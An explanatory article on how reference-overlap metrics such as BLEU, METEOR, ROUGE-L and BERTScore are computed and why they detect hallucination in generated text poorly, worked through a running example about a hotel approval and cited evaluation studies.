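# Factuality metrics and reference-overlap metrics for detecting hallucination in generated text

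## Source, reference and candidate: what a score can be compared with

Automatic evaluation metrics score machine-written text. Developers of language models, which are trained on large collections of text to generate more, rely on these metrics because paying people to read thousands of summaries or translations is slow and costly. For a long time, metrics usually measured how closely the output resembled an answer a person had written. One such metric is ROUGE, which counts the words the two texts share. *FFCI* (2020), which proposes a framework for evaluating summaries, surveyed 111 summarization papers from 2017 to 2020 and found that more than 95% used ROUGE. But a high ROUGE score does not show that a summary is true to its article, and language models often write fluent sentences that their source material contradicts or does not support. Researchers call such content hallucination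 and have built a second family of metrics to detect it.

Both families of metrics work with the same three texts. The source is the document, table or passage that the machine's text should draw on. The reference is an example of a good answer, usually written by a person. The candidate is the text being evaluated. For a program that summarizes news, the source is the article, the reference might be a journalist's summary, and the candidate is the program's summary. A program that writes match reports may instead use a table of scores as its source, and a chatbot may use the conversation so far.

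The names for these texts vary between papers. *Reference-free Evaluation Metrics for Text Generation* (Ito, van Deemter and Suzuki, 2025) calls the candidate the "hypothesis" and uses "context" for what is mostly the source. Some papers call the source "the reference", which can be confusing because a reference is ordinarily a separate text with flaws of its own.

### A running example

Suppose a local newspaper publishes two sentences about a hotel, someone writes a one-line summary of them, and three programs write one line each.

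| Text | Wording |
| --- | --- |
| Source | Councillors voted seven to three on Monday to approve a four-star hotel at East Cliff. Three Victorian hotels will be knocked down to make way for it. |
| Reference | councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff |
| Candidate A | councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff |
| Candidate B | plans to replace three old hotels got the go-ahead |
| Candidate C | councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth |

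Candidate A is false because one changed verb reverses the vote. Candidate B is a fair paraphrase because the article reports both the approval and the three hotels due for demolition, yet B shares no words with the reference. Candidate C repeats the reference and adds the place name Bournemouth. East Cliff is in Bournemouth, but the article never mentions the town.

### Two choices behind every metric

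The designer of a metric must choose which text to compare the candidate with. Reference-based metrics use a reference, and the reference-free metrics that matter for hallucination use the source.

References are expensive, and Ito and colleagues point out that many tasks need several because the same information can be expressed in many equally good ways. When candidate B is compared only with the reference, for example, it gets no credit for its "three old hotels", which come straight from the article but are missing from the reference.

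References can also contain hallucinations. In *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020) asked trained annotators to check summaries of 500 BBC articles from the XSum dataset. Of the journalists' summaries, which serve as the references, 76.9% contained at least one word that all three annotators marked as unsupported by the article. This is because each XSum reference is the opening sentence of its article, separated from the rest, and an opening sentence often includes facts that the remaining text does not repeat. A program that reproduced such a reference word for word would get a perfect reference-based score, even though its output was unfaithful to the source. The problem also occurs outside news. In *Survey of Hallucination in Natural Language Generation*, Ji, Lee and colleagues (2022) cite a count for WikiBio, a dataset that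 pairs Wikipedia fact boxes with the first sentences of the same pages, in which 62% of the sentences contain information missing from the box.

The other choice is how to compare the texts. The simplest way is to count shared words. A metric can instead match word vectors, which are lists of numbers that a language model computes for each word in its context, so that words used in similar ways have similar lists. Both methods compute a score from matches, and both count as overlap metrics. Other metrics use a model to judge whether one text supports another, either a model trained on labelled examples or a large language model given written instructions.

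The two choices are independent, and every combination exists. BLEU, an old metric from machine translation, counts the words and short phrases a candidate shares with a reference. BERTScore matches word vectors, usually between candidate and reference, but *Understanding Factuality in Abstractive Summarization with FRANK* (Pagnoni, Balachandran and Tsvetkov, 2021) computes it between the summary and the article. FactKB, a model trained on facts and then taught to check summaries, judges a summary against its article (Feng, Balachandran and colleagues, 2023, *FactKB*). An LLM judge, a large language model prompted to grade a candidate, can use either the source or a reference, depending on the prompt; *Can We Catch the Elephant?* (Qi, He and Yuan, 2024) describes evaluators built on ChatGPT both with and without a reference.

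| | Compared with the reference | Compared with the source |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Matching words or word vectors | BLEU | BERTScore between summary and article, as Pagnoni and colleagues used it |
| Trained judgment | An LLM judge given a model answer | FactKB |

Some metrics compare the generated text with both the source and the reference. One is PARENT, a word-matching score for text written from tables. A later version, PARENT-T, uses only the source table.

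### Hallucination, faithfulness and factuality

Hallucination means content that the source contradicts or does not support or, if there is no source, content that is false. Ji and colleagues divide hallucinations relative to a source into two kinds. An intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, as candidate A does. An extrinsic hallucination adds something that the source neither supports nor contradicts, like "in bournemouth" in candidate C. Pagnoni and colleagues list errors that closely parallel both kinds. Their example of a "relation error" is a summary saying that the US drug regulator rejected an Ebola vaccine it had approved, and their "out of article error" covers additions like C's. A paraphrase such as B is not a hallucination, and neither is anything a reader could infer from the source.

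Maynez and colleagues had earlier defined the first category, intrinsic hallucination, a little more broadly, as text that misuses material from the source, whether or not it directly contradicts the source. For example, one of their summarizers wrote "former London mayor Sadiq Khan" about an article that named Khan only as a likely candidate for the job.

Extrinsic additions can be true, but researchers disagree about how often they are. Maynez and colleagues found that more than 90% of them were wrong. Cao, Dong and Cheung (2021), in *Hallucinated but Factual! Inspecting the Factuality of Hallucinations in Abstractive Summarization*, found that about half were correct on the same dataset. They labelled 2,838 names, places, dates and numbers in 800 summaries by the model BART. Of these, 15.5% were missing from the article but true, such as the first name "Jean-Claude" for a politician whom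 the article called only Mr Juncker. Another 14.8% were missing and either false or impossible to confirm. Part of the gap probably comes from BART being a better summarizer than the models Maynez tested, and part from the unit of counting. Maynez's annotators judged whole summaries, so a single false word could make a summary count as wrong, whereas Cao and colleagues judged each name or number separately.

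Whether candidate C contains an error therefore depends on the rule applied. A strict editor would strike out "in bournemouth". Maynez and colleagues would accept it because true background knowledge can improve a summary. Liu, Gangal and colleagues (2025), in *A Unified Definition of Hallucination*, want evaluators to state which "world" they are checking claims against (a document, a database or reality) and to mark a claim they cannot check as unknown rather than as a hallucination. C would probably pass under that rule too.

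Faithfulness is agreement with the source, whether or not the source is true, while factuality, strictly speaking, is agreement with the world. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) gives the example of a source that says "Google was founded in 2001" and a model that answers 1998. That answer is correct but unfaithful, whereas 2001 would have been faithful but wrong. Like the answer 1998, candidate C is factual but not fully faithful.

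Many papers on summarization use "factuality" to mean faithfulness. Pagnoni and colleagues explain that in summarization the "world" is the article, which they take as ground truth. FactKB follows the same convention. It takes a summary and a document, and labels the summary "factual" if it is faithful to the document and "non-factual" if it is not. It does not check whether the document is right. If the newspaper had misreported the vote, a summary that repeated the mistake should still get the label "factual". On a strict reading of the task, Candidate C should get the label "non-factual", even though a map would confirm it.

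The vocabulary has also changed since language models began answering questions without a source text. One recent survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), uses "factuality hallucination" for conflicts with world knowledge and "faithfulness hallucination" for conflicts with the prompt or retrieved documents. Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, keep the older pair of terms but redefine "extrinsic" as inconsistent with the model's training data. Under their definition, a model whose training ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate when it names Tokyo as the host of the latest Summer Olympics. The answer is out of date, so it counts only as a factuality failure. In papers from 2025 or later, "extrinsic hallucination" may therefore have either the older meaning or this one.

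### How researchers test a metric

To test whether a metric detects hallucination, researchers have people label a set of candidates, run the metric on the same set, and measure how well its scores agree with the labels. FRANK, the benchmark of Pagnoni and colleagues, contains 2,250 summaries from nine combinations of summarizer and dataset. Three annotators read each sentence next to the article, decided whether it was factual in the sense just described, and if not, chose the type of error. Averaging over sentences gives each summary a human score between 0 and 1. On average, 91% of annotators agreed with the majority on a sentence.

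When the human labels and the metric's scores are both numbers, the usual measure of agreement is a correlation. Pearson correlation measures how close the points come to a straight line when the metric's scores are plotted against the human ones. It ranges from −1 to 1, and 0 means no linear relation. Spearman correlation is the same calculation on ranks, so only the order of the candidates counts. Suppose people rate four summaries 1, 2, 3 and 4 for faithfulness, and a metric gives them 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9. The order is the same, so the Spearman correlation is 1. The Pearson correlation is about 0.90 because the jump from 0.3 to 0.9 keeps the points from forming a straight line.

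Real values are much lower, and they depend on both of the choices in the table above. Replacing the reference with the source is evidently not enough by itself to improve them. Using some 2,000 XSum summaries labelled by Maynez and colleagues, *FFCI* reports a Pearson correlation of 0.128 between human judgments of faithfulness and BERTScore against the reference. Switching to the source lowered the correlation to −0.034. Matching the summary against individual sentences of the article, with the same underlying language model, raised it to 0.178. Choosing the best of 19 language models raised it to 0.476, but the choice was made on the same labelled summaries as the test, so this figure probably overstates how well the method works. ROUGE-1, which counts single words, had a correlation of 0.199 against the reference, −0.047 against the source and 0.361 with sentence matching.

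Correlations can also mislead when a test set mixes several summarizers. If one system writes clumsy summaries full of errors and another writes clean ones, a metric that only measures clumsiness will appear to detect errors. Pagnoni and colleagues found signs of this in their own data, where two metrics had a clearly steeper relation with human judgment across the whole collection than within the output of a single system. They therefore report partial correlations, which remove the effect of system and dataset.

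Other tests treat the problem as detection, with a yes-or-no label for each candidate. Take 100 summaries, of which 20 contain a hallucination, and a detector that flags 25, of which 15 really are hallucinated. Precision is the share of flagged summaries that deserve the flag, here 15 of 25, or 60%. Recall is the share of hallucinated summaries that the detector catches, 15 of 20, or 75%. Papers often merge the two into an F1 score, their harmonic mean, which comes to about 67%. It pays to check which class a paper is scoring, because the same detector has an F1 of about 90% if the aim is to pick out the faithful summaries. (Precision and recall also occur inside BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore, where they concern matched words and not detected errors.)

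Plain accuracy is a poor guide when one label is rare, a weakness that Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucination to Truth*, note for classification scores in general. A detector that never flags anything would label 80 of these 100 summaries correctly. Balanced accuracy corrects for this by averaging the success rates on the two classes. That detector gets 0% of the hallucinated summaries right and 100% of the faithful ones, so its balanced accuracy is 50%, no better than random guessing. The working detector gets 75% and 87.5%, so its balanced accuracy is about 81%. Feng and colleagues report balanced accuracy and F1 for FactKB on one set of news summaries, and both correlations on FRANK.

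All of these detection figures depend on a threshold, the score below which a candidate counts as hallucinated. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require one. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen faithful candidate scores higher than a randomly chosen hallucinated one, with ties counting half. Suppose three faithful summaries score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and two hallucinated ones score 0.5 and 0.3. The faithful summary scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.83, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation. TRUE, a benchmark that spans several kinds of text generation, uses this measure, according to Ji and colleagues. Anyone who deploys a metric with a high AUROC must still pick a threshold, and the best one for news summaries may be wrong for medical ones.

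## BLEU and METEOR: counting words shared with a reference

Kishore Papineni and three colleagues at IBM introduced BLEU, short for "bilingual evaluation understudy", in 2002 as a stand-in for human judges of machine translation. A developer runs a translation system over a test set of several hundred sentences, and BLEU gives the output a single score, which the developer can compare with the score of a rival system or an earlier version of the same one. BLEU compares the candidate translation with a reference translation written by a person, because the source is in a different language and there is little point in counting the words it shares with the candidate. Some test sets supplied four references for every sentence.

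Three years later, Banerjee and Lavie (2005) introduced *METEOR*, which also counts shared words but was meant to agree better with human scores, especially on single sentences. Both teams wanted to measure which of two systems translated better, not to detect hallucination.

### How to compute BLEU

An n-gram is a run of n consecutive words, so "east cliff" is a 2-gram (or bigram) and "a new hotel at" is a 4-gram. For each length from one to four words, BLEU computes precision, the share of the candidate's n-grams that also occur in the reference. Single-word matches suggest that the translation has the right content, and longer matches suggest that it reads fluently.

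A candidate can score high on plain precision by repeating a word from the reference. For example, "hotel hotel hotel hotel" would score 4/4 on single words. BLEU therefore clips the counts, crediting each n-gram at most as many times as it occurs in the reference (or, with several references, in the one that contains it most often). Here the reference has one "hotel", so the clipped precision is 1/4.

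Candidate A, "councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff", repeats no words, so clipping does not affect it. The reference does not contain "rejected" or any longer n-gram that includes it.

| Length of n-gram | Number in candidate A | Also in the reference | Precision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 word | 8 | 7 | 7/8 |
| 2 words | 7 | 5 | 5/7 |
| 3 words | 6 | 4 | 4/6 |
| 4 words | 5 | 3 | 3/5 |

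BLEU combines the four precisions into a geometric mean by multiplying them and taking the fourth root. For A, the product is 0.25 and the fourth root is about 0.71.

Precision alone would favour very short output. The fragment "a new hotel at" has perfect precision at all four lengths, although it leaves out half the sentence. BLEU corrects for this with a brevity penalty, a factor that depends on the length of the candidate, c, and the length of the reference, r. The factor is 1 if the candidate is at least as long as the reference and e^(1 − r/c) if it is shorter. For a four-word fragment and an eight-word reference, it comes to e^(−1), or about 0.37, and so does the fragment's BLEU. The whole formula, with p1 to p4 for the four precisions, is:

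BLEU = brevity penalty × (p1 × p2 × p3 × p4)^(1/4)

Candidate C contains the entire reference plus "in bournemouth". Its precisions are 8/10, 7/9, 6/8 and 5/7, it incurs no brevity penalty, and its BLEU is 0.76. Candidate B, the fair paraphrase, shares no word with the reference and scores 0, far below the sentence that reverses the vote.

BLEU was designed for whole test sets rather than single sentences. It adds up the matches and the n-grams over all sentences before dividing. If A, B and C were one system's output for three different sentences, the pooled precisions would be 15/27, 12/24, 10/21 and 8/18, and BLEU would be 0.49. B's zeros lower the score but don't make it zero. Papers usually multiply the result by 100, so this system would have a BLEU of 49, and a "point" of BLEU is 0.01 on the scale used here.

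### Zero counts, tokenization and SacreBLEU

BLEU's geometric mean is zero if any of its terms is zero. A short sentence can easily share several words with its reference but no run of four, which is why Banerjee and Lavie warned that BLEU scores for single sentences can be meaningless. The usual fix is smoothing, which replaces a zero count with a small positive number. Chen and Cherry (2014) compared several ways to choose that number in *A Systematic Comparison of Smoothing Techniques for Sentence-Level BLEU*.

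*Considerations for meaningful sign language machine translation based on glosses* (2022) uses smoothed BLEU to score a sequence of glosses, which are written labels for signs, such as HAMBURG1*. Four of the candidate's seven labels are in the ten-label reference, and one bigram matches, but no run of three or four labels does. The software counts the first zero as half a match and the second as a quarter, so the precisions for three- and four-label runs become 10% and 6.25%. This smoothing raises the BLEU score from 0 to 10.18 points.

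The score in this example also depends heavily on tokenization, the step that splits a text into the units to be counted. By default, the software separates punctuation from words, so each asterisk in the labels counts as a word. The candidate's asterisks then match the reference's, no zero counts remain, and BLEU rises to 25.61 points for the same pair of texts.

The shifts are usually smaller on ordinary text, but still large enough to matter. In *A Call for Clarity in Reporting BLEU Scores*, Post (2018) rescored one system's output in twelve translation directions under several common settings. The scores for one direction typically varied by about a point. The largest difference was 1.8 points, from 31.2 to 33.0 for German to English. Ignoring capital letters added another 1.2 points to the higher score. In a separate comparison, on English to Finnish, adding a second reference raised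 the score of the same translation from 22.04 to 25.25. Many papers had reported improvements smaller than these differences.

Capital letters can do a lot of damage in a short sentence. "Councillors approved a new hotel at East Cliff" is the reference word for word, but if the program treats capitals as different letters, its BLEU against the lower-case reference is only 0.52. Candidate A gets 0.71. (The running example is all in lower case to keep this complication out of the arithmetic.)

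Post's remedy was SacreBLEU, a free program that takes raw output, applies its own fixed tokenization, downloads the references for standard test sets so that users never handle them, and prints a short string recording the settings. Two scores with the same string are comparable. Post had looked up seven well-cited translation papers and could not tell which settings four of them had used, including the 2017 paper that introduced the Transformer, the design behind most modern language models. SacreBLEU has not entirely solved the problem, because people don't always use it properly. *Scientific Credibility of Machine Translation Research* (2021), a review of 769 papers, found that researchers often left out the string and still copied BLEU scores from earlier papers without knowing what tokenization those papers had used.

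### How to compute METEOR

Banerjee and Lavie mainly criticized BLEU for leaving out recall, the share of the reference that the candidate covers. Recall is hard to define when a candidate can draw its matches from several references at once, so BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. METEOR avoids this problem by scoring the candidate against each reference separately and keeping the best score.

METEOR first pairs words in the candidate with words in the reference, one to one, in three passes. The first pass pairs identical words. The second pairs leftover words that have the same stem, such as "hotel" and "hotels". The third pairs synonyms, using WordNet, an electronic dictionary that groups words into sets with a shared meaning. Two words count as synonyms if they share any set, and METEOR does not check which meaning each word has in context. If a word could be paired with more than one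 other word, METEOR chooses the largest possible set of pairs. If several sets are equally large, it chooses the one with the fewest crossing lines when one sentence is written above the other and a line connects each pair.

Precision, P, is then the share of the candidate's words that have a partner, and recall, R, is the share of the reference's words that do. METEOR combines them in a weighted mean that leans heavily towards recall:

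F = 10PR / (R + 9P)

Word order enters through chunks. A chunk is a run of paired words that are adjacent, and in the same order, in both texts. Scattered matches make many chunks, and METEOR lowers the score accordingly:

penalty = 0.5 × (chunks / matches)³

METEOR = F × (1 − penalty)

In candidate A, seven of the eight words match words in the reference, so P and R are both 7/8 and F is 0.875. The wrong verb splits the matches into two chunks, "councillors" and "a new hotel at east cliff". The penalty is 0.5 × (2/7)³, or about 0.01, and the score is 0.86. Candidate C covers the whole reference in one chunk, so R is 1. P is 0.8, and the score is 0.97.

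Candidate B now gets some credit because the second pass matches its "hotels" with the reference's "hotel". P is 1/9, R is 1/8 and F is about 0.12. The single match forms one chunk, so the penalty is at its maximum of 0.5 and the score is 0.06. A dictionary of single-word synonyms would not link "got the go-ahead" to "approved". These figures use the 2005 formula. Later releases of METEOR changed the weights, so current software gives somewhat different numbers.

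### ROUGE-L

Much of the evidence on summaries uses ROUGE-L, a ROUGE metric based on the longest common subsequence, which is the longest list of words that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. Recall is the length of that list divided by the length of the reference, and precision is the same length divided by that of the candidate. ROUGE began as a recall measure, but papers now often report the F1 score, which combines the two (Becker, Wahle and colleagues, *Text Generation*, 2026). For candidate A, the list skips the verb and has seven words, so recall, precision and F1 are all 0.875. F1 is 0.89 for C and 0 for B.

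### Why false sentences can outscore true ones

Two more candidates help show what drives these scores. One replaces "new" with "four-star", a detail from the article, and the other adds an invented crime to C.

| Candidate | Faithful to the article? | BLEU | METEOR | ROUGE-L |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff | No | 0.71 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| B: plans to replace three old hotels got the go-ahead | Yes | 0 | 0.06 | 0 |
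| C: councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth | Adds a place name | 0.76 | 0.97 | 0.89 |
| councillors approved a four-star hotel at east cliff | Yes | 0.50 | 0.86 | 0.88 |
| councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth after a bribe from the developer | No | 0.44 | 0.91 | 0.67 |

BLEU treats all words as equally relevant, which Iyyer's university course slides *Evaluating text generation* (2024) list as a drawback. Candidate A loses one word match and the n-grams around it because it uses "rejected". "Councillors backed a new hotel at east cliff" would be true, but it would lose exactly the same n-grams and also score 0.71.

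BLEU scores also depend on the position of the unmatched word, because a word in the middle of a sentence belongs to more n-grams than a word near the edge. "Four-star" keeps four of the five 4-grams from matching, whereas "rejected" affects only two, so the accurate sentence with the extra detail scores 0.50 and the false one scores 0.71. METEOR and ROUGE-L give the two sentences the same score.

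Giving rare words more weight would not solve this. NIST, a variant of BLEU, gives less credit for common n-grams, and *N-Gram Matching Metrics* lists another frequency-weighted variant from 2004. Such weighting would make a verb count for more than an "a", but "rejected" and "backed" would both still be missing from the reference, and the count would not distinguish a change of meaning from a change of wording.

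The sentence about the bribe shows the drawback of favouring recall. It contains the complete reference, so its recall is perfect, and the eight words that follow barely lower its METEOR score. It scores 0.91, higher than the accurate "four-star" sentence. BLEU penalises the extra words more because it measures precision, but it would penalise eight extra words taken straight from the article just as much.

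Good paraphrases score low for a separate reason, the shortage of references. If a sentence has five places where a writer could choose among three suitable expressions, it can be written in 243 ways, yet most datasets supply a single reference, as Becker and colleagues point out. Even professional translators get low BLEU scores, according to Iyyer.

If a second journalist had written "plans to replace three old hotels were approved" and we added that as a reference, B's BLEU would rise from 0 to 0.59. A's would stay at 0.71, because an extra reference can add matches but not remove them. Adding references therefore makes the metric fairer to accurate paraphrases but doesn't help it detect false statements.

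In an extreme case from question answering, Krishna and colleagues (2021) tested a "system" that answers a question only by repeating it. Iyyer's slides reproduce the result, including an example in which the system repeats "Why are almost all boats white?" about twenty times. The system scored 20.0 on ROUGE-L, while human-written answers scored 21.2. The two real systems in the comparison scored 16.1 and 24.4, the second higher than the human-written answers.

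### The case for word counting, and its record in translation

These metrics remain in use after two decades of such examples because they are inexpensive and fast to run, and because anyone with the same texts and settings gets the same score. Post criticizes how BLEU scores are reported but calls the metric a boon that, together with human evaluation, guided a decade and a half of progress in translation.

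A single faithful paraphrase may score 0, but if two systems paraphrase about equally often, this lowers both scores, and the difference between their totals over a thousand sentences can still reflect quality. This works only for systems with similar writing habits. If one system keeps to the most predictable wording and the other writes more freely, the difference in style also affects the scores.

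Banerjee and Lavie's own tests fit this argument. They used 920 Chinese sentences, each with four reference translations, and the English output of seven systems. Two judges had rated every output sentence from 1 to 5 for adequacy (whether it conveys the meaning) and fluency. Across the seven systems, the Pearson correlation between the average human rating and the metric was 0.817 for BLEU and 0.964 for METEOR. Single-word recall alone reached 0.941, so most of METEOR's advantage came from counting reference words the candidate left out. Seven systems are weak evidence for ranking one metric above another, but both metrics clearly put the systems in roughly the right order.

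METEOR's correlation with the judges was much lower on single sentences. Computed within each system and then averaged, it was 0.331 for Chinese and 0.347 for a similar Arabic set. Exact matching alone gave 0.293 and 0.312, so stems and synonyms added only a little. Part of the problem was that the judges often disagreed with one another, and adjusting the ratings for their differences raised METEOR's figures to 0.365 and 0.403. Banerjee and Lavie gave no sentence-level figure for BLEU because they thought the comparison would be unfair to a metric built for whole test sets. The sentence-level figures are the relevant ones for detecting hallucinations, because the question is whether a particular text is wrong.

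Later and much larger comparisons turned against BLEU even for ranking systems. Most of them come from WMT, the annual Conference on Machine Translation, which collects human ratings of many systems and tests metrics on them. The organizers gave their 2022 report the subtitle "Stop using BLEU – neural metrics are better and more robust", and *Large Language Models as Annotators for Machine Translation Quality Estimation* (2026) still cites it. *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems* (2025) likewise refers to studies from 2021 to 2023 in which BLEU and chrF++ correlated poorly with human judgments. (chrF and its extension chrF++ count shared runs of characters, so "hotel" and "hotels" match almost completely.)

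*Findings of the WMT25 Shared Task on Automated Translation Evaluation Systems* (Lavie, Hanneman and colleagues, 2025) compared dozens of metrics on the output of around 20 translation systems per language pair. The table gives averages over the 14 language pairs that had references. The middle column is the share of system pairs in which the metric and the human raters preferred the same system. The last column is a similar rate for pairs of translations of the same passage, adjusted for ties.

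| Metric | Agreement on systems | Agreement on single passages |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4.1 as an LLM judge, without a reference | 84.9% | 48.9% |
| chrF | 78.3% | 55.4% |
| BLEU | 76.7% | 54.3% |
| COMET-22, a neural model trained on human ratings | 70.1% | 53.9% |
| Sentinel-cand, a model shown only the translation | 57.3% | 49.4% |

BLEU beat COMET-22, the kind of metric that was supposed to replace it. Lavie and colleagues do not fully explain the result, but they mention that the organizers deliberately chose difficult texts, used fewer and longer passages than in earlier years, and covered a wider range of languages. Another likely reason is that developers now tune some translation systems to do well on neural metrics, which inflates those systems' scores. To examine this problem, Lavie and colleagues recomputed a closely related measure of agreement on a selected set of systems.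 COMET-22 rose from 0.709 to 0.770, while BLEU stayed at about 0.77. On that evidence, the two metrics perform equally well, and the 2022 advice looks too broad.

The result gives little support for using BLEU to judge individual texts. Sentinel-cand scores a translation from its text alone, without the source or a reference, and its scores still agreed with human judgments on 49.4% of the single-passage comparisons. BLEU, which uses a professional translation as a reference, had an agreement rate only about five percentage points higher.

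That comparison did not include METEOR among its baseline metrics, and translation researchers who want a word-matching score now have other options. For example, *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) uses chrF alongside neural metrics and an LLM judge, citing chrF's strong performance in 2025. The contest made the evaluation of translations in context a primary focus of its 2026 round (WMT, 2026).

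Both metrics remain common outside translation. In a review of research on text generation, Becker and colleagues counted the papers from 2017 to 2023 that used or discussed each metric: 69 for BLEU, 46 for ROUGE, 32 for METEOR and 13 for BERTScore. They recommend using overlap metrics only for constrained tasks, such as summaries that copy their sentences from the source.

Recent papers often give overlap scores a more modest label than factuality and measure faithfulness separately. Evgin, Karadeniz and Yıldız (2026), in *Abstracts or full text?*, tested small language models that summarize biomedical articles for lay readers. They list ROUGE, BLEU, METEOR and BERTScore under "relevance" and use three other metrics, which compare the summary with the source, for factual consistency. The two groups of metrics can rank models differently. On eLife articles, Qwen3.5-0.8B had a higher METEOR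 score after training on abstracts than after training on full articles (0.25 versus 0.16), but a lower score on SummaC, one of the factual consistency metrics (0.67 versus 0.99). Evgin and colleagues average all their metrics with equal weight, including four for readability, so resemblance to the reference makes up 36% of the overall score and factual consistency 27%.

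## BERTScore: matching words by their vectors

BLEU gives candidate B no credit, and METEOR almost none, because "got the go-ahead" and "approved" are different strings of letters. Zhang, Kishore and colleagues (2019), in *BERTScore*, proposed comparing word vectors instead of spellings. In their example, the reference is "people like foreign cars", and BLEU and METEOR rate "people like visiting places abroad" above "consumers prefer imported cars". They designed BERTScore to correct this ranking.

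### Contextual vectors

BERTScore is named after BERT, a language model trained on large amounts of text to predict hidden words. To fill the gap in "councillors ___ a new hotel", BERT has to use the words on either side. It represents each word as a vector (a list of 768 numbers in the standard version) that depends on the surrounding words. The "cliff" in "east cliff" therefore gets a different vector from the "cliff" in "she fell off a cliff", whereas older methods stored one fixed vector per word.

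Cosine similarity measures how close two vectors are by the cosine of the angle between them. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they point in opposite directions. It equals the sum of the products of the vectors' corresponding numbers, divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), the products add up to 24 and each vector has length 5, so the similarity is 24/25, or 0.96.

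### How to compute BERTScore

BERT works with tokens, which are whole words or pieces of rarer ones. The examples below treat each word as one token. The calculation has four steps:

1. Run the candidate and the reference through the model separately to get a vector for every token.
2. Compute the cosine similarity of every candidate token with every reference token.
3. For each token, keep only its highest similarity to any token in the other text.
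4. Average these best similarities over the candidate's tokens to get precision, P, and over the reference's tokens to get recall, R.

The usual BERTScore is F1, which is 2PR / (P + R).

The matching in step 3 is "greedy", meaning that several tokens may choose the same partner, whereas METEOR pairs words one to one. BERTScore also has no penalty for scrambled order, so word order affects the score only through the vectors. Zhang and colleagues tried finding the best overall matching instead, but it brought no consistent improvement.

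The table applies the formula to the hotel example with invented similarities. Identical words get 1.0, "approved" and "rejected" get 0.9, and a word with no real counterpart still gets 0.85 for its closest match. For candidate B, the best matches average 0.90 in both directions. A real model would score the identical words slightly below 1.0, because changing the verb also changes the context of the words around it.

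| Candidate (toy similarities) | P | R | F1 | Rescaled F1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A: councillors rejected a new hotel at east cliff | 0.9875 | 0.9875 | 0.9875 | 0.92 |
| B: plans to replace three old hotels got the go-ahead | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.33 |
| C: councillors approved a new hotel at east cliff in bournemouth | 0.97 | 1 | 0.985 | 0.90 |
| C with "after a bribe from the developer" | 0.934 | 1 | 0.966 | 0.77 |
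| councillors approved a hotel | 1 | 0.925 | 0.961 | 0.74 |

Candidate A has seven matches at 1.0 and one at 0.9, for an average of 0.9875, higher than any true sentence in the table. Candidate B scores far higher than it did under BLEU but still ranks last.

Added content can lower only precision, and omissions can lower only recall. F1 combines the two, so the invented bribe lowers the score slightly less than the harmless omissions in the last row do. Reporting precision separately would distinguish these two sentences, but, as with BLEU, true details from the article would also lower precision if the reference omitted them.

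### Weights, layers and rescaling

The plain average gives "a" the same weight as "approved". An optional setting weights each token by its inverse document frequency, or idf, which is −log of the share of reference sentences in the test set that contain it. In a set of 1,000 references, a token found in 500 of them gets a weight of 0.7, and a token found in only one gets 6.9. This would make A's verb count for more, but even if the verb carried half the weight of the sentence, A's score would fall only to 0.95. Zhang and colleagues found that idf helped with image captions but made little consistent difference in translation, so they left it off for most of their experiments.

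A user must also choose a model and a layer. BERT and similar models process text in a series of layers, each producing a new set of vectors, and the last layer is seldom the best for BERTScore. Zhang and colleagues compared layers by how well their scores agreed with human ratings of translations. For English, they recommend the 17th of the 24 layers in RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same type as BERT. The layer also matters for newer models. *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026) computed BERTScore from every layer of several models to judge speech transcripts. With a well-chosen layer, scores from BERT-type models matched human judgments about as well as scores from the best text-generating language models, which are much larger.

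Raw BERTScores cluster near the top of the scale because even unrelated words tend to have fairly similar vectors. In *What Comes Next?* (2026), a benchmark for story-based generation, 32 system configurations had BERTScores between 8.02 and 9.08 on a ten-point scale, while LLM judges gave the same configurations scores from 3.30 to 9.39. The two rankings still agreed fairly well, with a Spearman correlation of 0.70.

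Zhang and colleagues therefore offer a rescaled version. They paired random sentences from the web, a million pairs for each language and model, and took the average BERTScore of these unrelated pairs as a baseline, b. The rescaled score is

(F − b) / (1 − b)

so that a pair no better than random gets about 0 and a perfect match gets 1. With b = 0.85, as in the table, candidate A's 0.9875 becomes 0.92. The real baseline for English is similar. One German-to-English system has a raw score of 0.943 and a rescaled score of 0.664, which implies that b is about 0.83. Rescaling makes scores easier to read, but it cannot change the order of two candidates.

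### Agreement with people

The main test in the 2019 paper used human ratings of 149 systems in 14 translation directions, taken from the 2018 translation conference. On single sentences, BERTScore agreed with the ratings more closely than BLEU in every direction. Agreement was measured by Kendall correlation, which compares how many pairs of translations a metric ranks in the same order as people with how many it ranks in the opposite order. For German to English, the correlation was 0.550 for BERTScore and 0.415 for BLEU. For Chinese to English, it was 0.264 for BERTScore and 0.178 for BLEU.

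BERTScore had less room to improve on BLEU in ranking whole systems, because BLEU's Pearson correlation with human judgments already exceeded 0.94 in 12 of the 14 translation directions. BERTScore correlated less well than BLEU for Turkish to English (0.499 versus 0.657), although that comparison had only five systems.

Individual sentences show where the gain comes from. Zhang and colleagues ranked 560 translations separately by human rating, BERTScore and BLEU. One translation had "According to Hungarian view" where the reference had "According to opinion in Hungary". It ranked 23rd by human rating, 96th by BERTScore and 465th by BLEU.

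In two other tests, BERTScore's recall matched human judgments better than its precision, which is the part that can register additions. On a set of shortened texts, recall had a correlation of 0.64 with human ratings of how much meaning survived, compared with 0.36 for precision, 0.53 for METEOR and 0.46 for BLEU. Across twelve image-captioning systems, recall had a correlation of 0.888 with human preference, while precision had −0.105. Precision probably did worse on captions partly because a good caption often mentions something real that the reference captions leave out.

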